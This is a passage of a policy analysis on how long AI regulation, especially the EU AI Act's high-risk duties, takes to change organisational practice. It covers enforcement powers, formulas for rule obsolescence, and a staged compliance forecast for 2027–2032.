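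Wedd uses a much stricter endpoint for AI than for aviation. The AI lag ends only when some country enforces a law specifically against prompt injection, a trick in which text that a model reads contains instructions that override its user's. For aviation, a regulator's order to withdraw a product is enough. By that standard, the US order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 would give AI a lag of days.

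*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes a more consistent rule for deciding when the lag ends for AI-controlled robots. A new enforceable duty or the opening of a formal review ends it, but a public statement or preliminary consultation doesn't. This rule would make industries easier to compare, though a formal review can begin years before anyone works differently.

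### New models on old systems

AI systems differ from bank databases and train brakes in ways that could shorten the lag, most importantly in how often developers replace their models. Deployers benefit less from this because they connect new models to old systems, and replacing the model does little to help them meet duties that depend on those systems. A bank can replace its credit-scoring model in weeks, but the model may take each customer's payment history from a loan system that the bank installed in the 1990s and return its score to a screen that is just as old. To check the training data, the bank has to trace the figures back through the loan system, which is the data lineage problem that the largest banks have struggled with. To let staff overrule the score, it may have to change the screen.

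Other differences could make the lag longer. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare AI rules with the GDPR, which companies could partly implement through ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. That standard covers how an organisation works, but an AI rule also has to cover how a product behaves, and a model can behave differently on inputs that nobody tested. A credit model that is fair in 2028 may be unfair in 2029 because different people are applying. Companies will therefore probably fall out of compliance more often than under older rules. Wasi and colleagues call the GDPR a success, but that is too generous if judged by how websites treat visitors who refuse cookies.

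The number of AI systems is also growing while organisations try to bring them under control. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more organisations were adopting responsible-AI policies, but that this work was not keeping pace with deployment. If a company has tested 5 of its 10 AI systems, and a year later has tested 12 of 30, the tested share has fallen from 50 to 40 percent even though the number tested has more than doubled.

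The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that in safety-critical work the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If that is true of medical diagnosis, for example, regulators have time to set safety requirements before most hospitals depend on AI. There is clearly no such lag for office assistants and chatbots.

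### Can AI speed up compliance?

AI itself may reduce the delay, because it can now do technical work on software that used to take people years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Earlier, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

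Hobbyists have also used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026). A benefits agency with an undocumented payment program from 1985 has a similar problem. If AI can work out what the program does, the agency depends much less on retired programmers.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that games suit AI agents so well because the agents can check the rebuilt program automatically against the original. The agency could do something similar by running the old and new programs on the same claims and comparing the payments. But someone with authority still has to decide which of the old program's exceptions the law requires and which are mistakes that nobody noticed, because the comparison won't show that.

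Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will.

How much AI helps depends on how much of the delay is technical work. If that work takes up a share *s* of the total time and AI does it *k* times as fast, the new total is

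(1 − s) + s/k

of the old one. For a five-year project and AI that works ten times as fast:

| Share of the time spent on technical work | New length of the project |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 years |
| 30% | 3.7 years |
| 60% | 2.3 years |
| 90% | 1 year |

The Australian health agency's browser upgrade belongs in the top row because nearly all of its 11 months were spent waiting for other people. Replacing a large legacy system probably belongs somewhere in the middle, so AI could save such a project a year or more.

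Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how institutions could shorten the slow human steps. Some ways are simple, such as asking several managers for approval at the same time.

AI could also widen the gap between paperwork and practice. A hospital's safety officer with 82 unassessed tools might use AI to draft all 82 safety files in a day, without anyone examining the tools. AI will probably speed up documentation a lot, testing somewhat, and changes to decisions least.

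### Will regulators be stricter?

Political pressure on AI companies grew during 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the European Commission publicly discussed recalling models, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had once opposed. But in the same months, the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems and weakened its rule on AI literacy.

The amendment that postponed the duties also gave regulators new powers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Office can inspect business premises and fine companies for each day that they ignore its orders. The daily limit is 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. A company with a turnover of €365 million a year takes in €1 million a day, so it could have to pay

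0.05 × €1 million = €50,000 a day.

That is about 30 times the daily interest a company saves by delaying €10 million of compliance work, so a penalty near the limit would cost the company more than it saved by waiting. The AI Office must also publish its decisions, including the companies' names and any penalties.

But most high-risk systems fall outside these powers. The powers cover AI systems that a company builds on its own or its group's general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities will supervise most other systems, such as a typical bank's credit model or a small vendor's hiring tool. Governments were late in setting up those authorities.

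Enforcement will therefore probably be stronger than in the past for the largest developers, but no stronger for most deployers in the first two or three years. The GDPR also began with few large fines. A serious accident could change this quickly, as the 737 MAX crashes did in aviation.

### Rules that go out of date

A rule can become obsolete before people follow it. Let *L* be the lag from publication until practice changes, and *T* the rule's useful life, from publication until the technology has changed so much that the rule no longer reduces risk. People can then follow the rule for at most *T* − *L* of its useful years, or a share of

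1 − L/T.

If *L* is longer than *T*, the share is zero. The formula gives a maximum because some organisations never comply and others lapse.

| Lag | Useful life 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 years | 0% | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| 8 years | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties for listed uses increased the legal lag from 2.1 to 3.4 years. Even if every firm changed its practice on the application date, firms would follow a rule with a ten-year useful life for 66 percent of that life instead of 79 percent. For a rule with a five-year life, the share would drop from 59 to 32 percent.

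Wedd thinks a law that takes 24 months to pass will probably regulate an obsolete kind of AI. That is a real danger for a law that names a type of model or a number of computing operations. The danger is smaller for a law that makes employers check whom their hiring software rejects, because the check will be needed whatever model the software uses.

Narrow rules go out of date sooner than broad ones, but they also change practice sooner. An order to install a particular patch might take 20 days to change practice and go out of date 200 days after it is issued, so it would be effective for 90 percent of its useful life. A broad duty to manage risk might take eight years to change practice and go out of date after 20, so it would be effective for 60 percent. Legislators who want a rule to last should therefore not assume that the broadest wording will do the most good.

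Waiting for better knowledge has a similar drawback. Liu cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences and harder to control once it is deeply embedded. A legislator who waits can write a rule that stays useful for longer, but organisations will by then have more systems to change, so the lag will also increase.

The formula counts every year equally, which can understate a late rule's value. Suppose the use of AI doubles every year, the rule's useful life is five years and the lag is three. People follow the rule for only 40 percent of its life, but those last two years contain

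(2⁵ − 2³) ÷ (2⁵ − 1) = 24 ÷ 31 ≈ 77 percent

of all the use.

However, a safety requirement can only help prevent a single catastrophe if companies change their practice before it happens. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar objection to the plan of Anthropic's head. Amodei wants to start with transparency laws such as SB 53, which would provide evidence for stricter laws later, yet he has estimated that "powerful AI" is only one or two years away. SB 53 took almost a year from its introduction to its application date, and the first official reports under it are due from January 2027. A stricter law based on those reports could hardly apply before 2028, even if legislators moved just as fast, and companies would then still have to comply. The plan makes sense if powerful AI is ten years away, but not if Amodei's estimate is right.

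### A forecast for December 2027

The EU's high-risk duties for hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses are due to apply from 2 December 2027. To make a forecast that others can later check, one has to define the event. Take the systems in large organisations that the duties will cover, and ask when half of them will have reached each of three stages:

| Stage | What counts | Likely range | Central estimate |
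|---|---|---|---|
| Filing documents | The required documents exist and are complete | December 2027 to mid-2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Running tests | Someone has tested the system as staff use it, and repeats the tests after changes | End of 2028 to end of 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Changing decisions | Test results or human reviews regularly change the system or overrule it | End of 2029 to after 2037 | Late 2032 |

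These dates are judgements. Each range is meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the true date, provided the EU does not postpone the duties again.

Documents should come first, since organisations can write most of them without changing old systems, much as websites updated their privacy policies for the GDPR. The range extends to mid-2029 because many of these documents will have gaps, like the US agencies' entries on their high-impact AI.

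The estimate for tests starts from the banks. The typical bank took at most about three years after its deadline to become "largely compliant" on data architecture. Subtract one year, because organisations can replace AI systems faster than core databases and AI can help to write and run the tests. Then add half a year, because the technical standards will arrive late and few deployers have a supervisor who knows them as well as bank supervisors know banks. That gives

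3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 years

after December 2027, or mid-2030. Someone who weighs these adjustments differently could easily arrive at 2029 or 2032.

Decisions are the hardest stage to forecast. Late 2032 is a little over eight years after the Act's publication, close to the average time it takes for a medical guideline to be used for half of eligible patients. The range has no firm upper end because some requirements, such as the one for safety files in English hospitals, still weren't met in half of the cases they applied to after more than a decade.

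There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that the EU will postpone at least some of the duties again, probably by about a year. The EU postponed the medical device rules more than once, and the standard on risk management may not take legal effect until the middle of 2027. But the EU has now chosen fixed dates for the duties, and the amendment requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. Another postponement would move all three central estimates by roughly its own length. Adding the average delay of three months to each estimate would not match either outcome.

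The forecast also leaves out exempt systems, which will at first be most of those in use. Suppose organisations replace or significantly change 20 percent of the remaining exempt systems each year. By mid-2030, the duties would cover

1 − 0.8^2.5 ≈ 43 percent

of the systems. If half of these had been through proper tests, that would be only about 21 percent of all the high-risk systems in use. If the yearly rate were 60 percent, the duties would cover 90 percent and the tested share would be about 45 percent. The rate at which organisations replace their AI therefore matters as much as how quickly they comply.

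### Other published timelines

According to the European Parliament's timeline, the AI Act "will take full effect in 2028". That date refers only to legal force, and it leaves out existing systems for public authorities, which have until 2030.

Experts were cautious even about the original dates. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act* asked a panel whether they agreed that organisations would be ready to meet the requirements as they phased in over the next 12 months. Twenty percent agreed, 47 percent disagreed and the rest did neither. Richard Benjamins of OdiseIA, a Spanish group that studies the social effects of AI, called two years "just about the minimum" for an organisation to prepare. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation guessed it would take "the better part of a decade" to work out what the law meant in real products.

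Benjamins and Surman were estimating how long different changes take. Benjamins's two years may be enough for a well-run company to list its systems and write its documents. Surman's decade, counted from the Act's publication, would end in the early 2030s, close to the central estimate for when decisions will change, though he was also guessing.

Several panellists expected regulators to hold back on enforcement at first. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the AI Office had been clear that it would allow a period without fines, as happened under the GDPR. If national authorities do the same for high-risk systems, dates near the end of each range become more likely.

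### Signs that would change the forecast

Some of the evidence will arrive before the duties apply:

| Sign | When to look | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission has cited standards on risk management and data quality | June to September 2027 | If it has, another postponement becomes unlikely; if it hasn't by September, the chance rises to about a half |
| The Commission has published its guidance and template for monitoring systems after sale | Due by 2 September 2027 | If it is late, tests start later |
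| Vendors launch many products just before the cut-off | Autumn 2027 | More systems stay exempt for longer |
| National authorities test systems themselves instead of only reading files | 2028 | Tests could come up to a year sooner |
| Standards bodies revise the first standards | 2028 and 2029 | Some compliant systems lapse |

The last of these is quite likely. According to CEN-CENELEC, when a draft standard skips the formal vote, the committee leaves the comments from the public consultation for the next version, which it begins to prepare as soon as the first is published. A firm that builds its procedures around the first version may soon have to change them, as merchants did when the card-security standard changed.

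Surveys in which firms say they expect to be ready should hardly change the forecast, because the large banks were so wrong about when they would be ready.

Researchers could get better evidence without waiting for the high-risk duties. As Clancy pointed out, the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August 2026. Anyone can check whether a bank complies by opening a chat with it. By checking a few hundred banks every three months, researchers could measure how long this simple duty takes to change practice, and the result would be a sensible lower limit for the harder duties.
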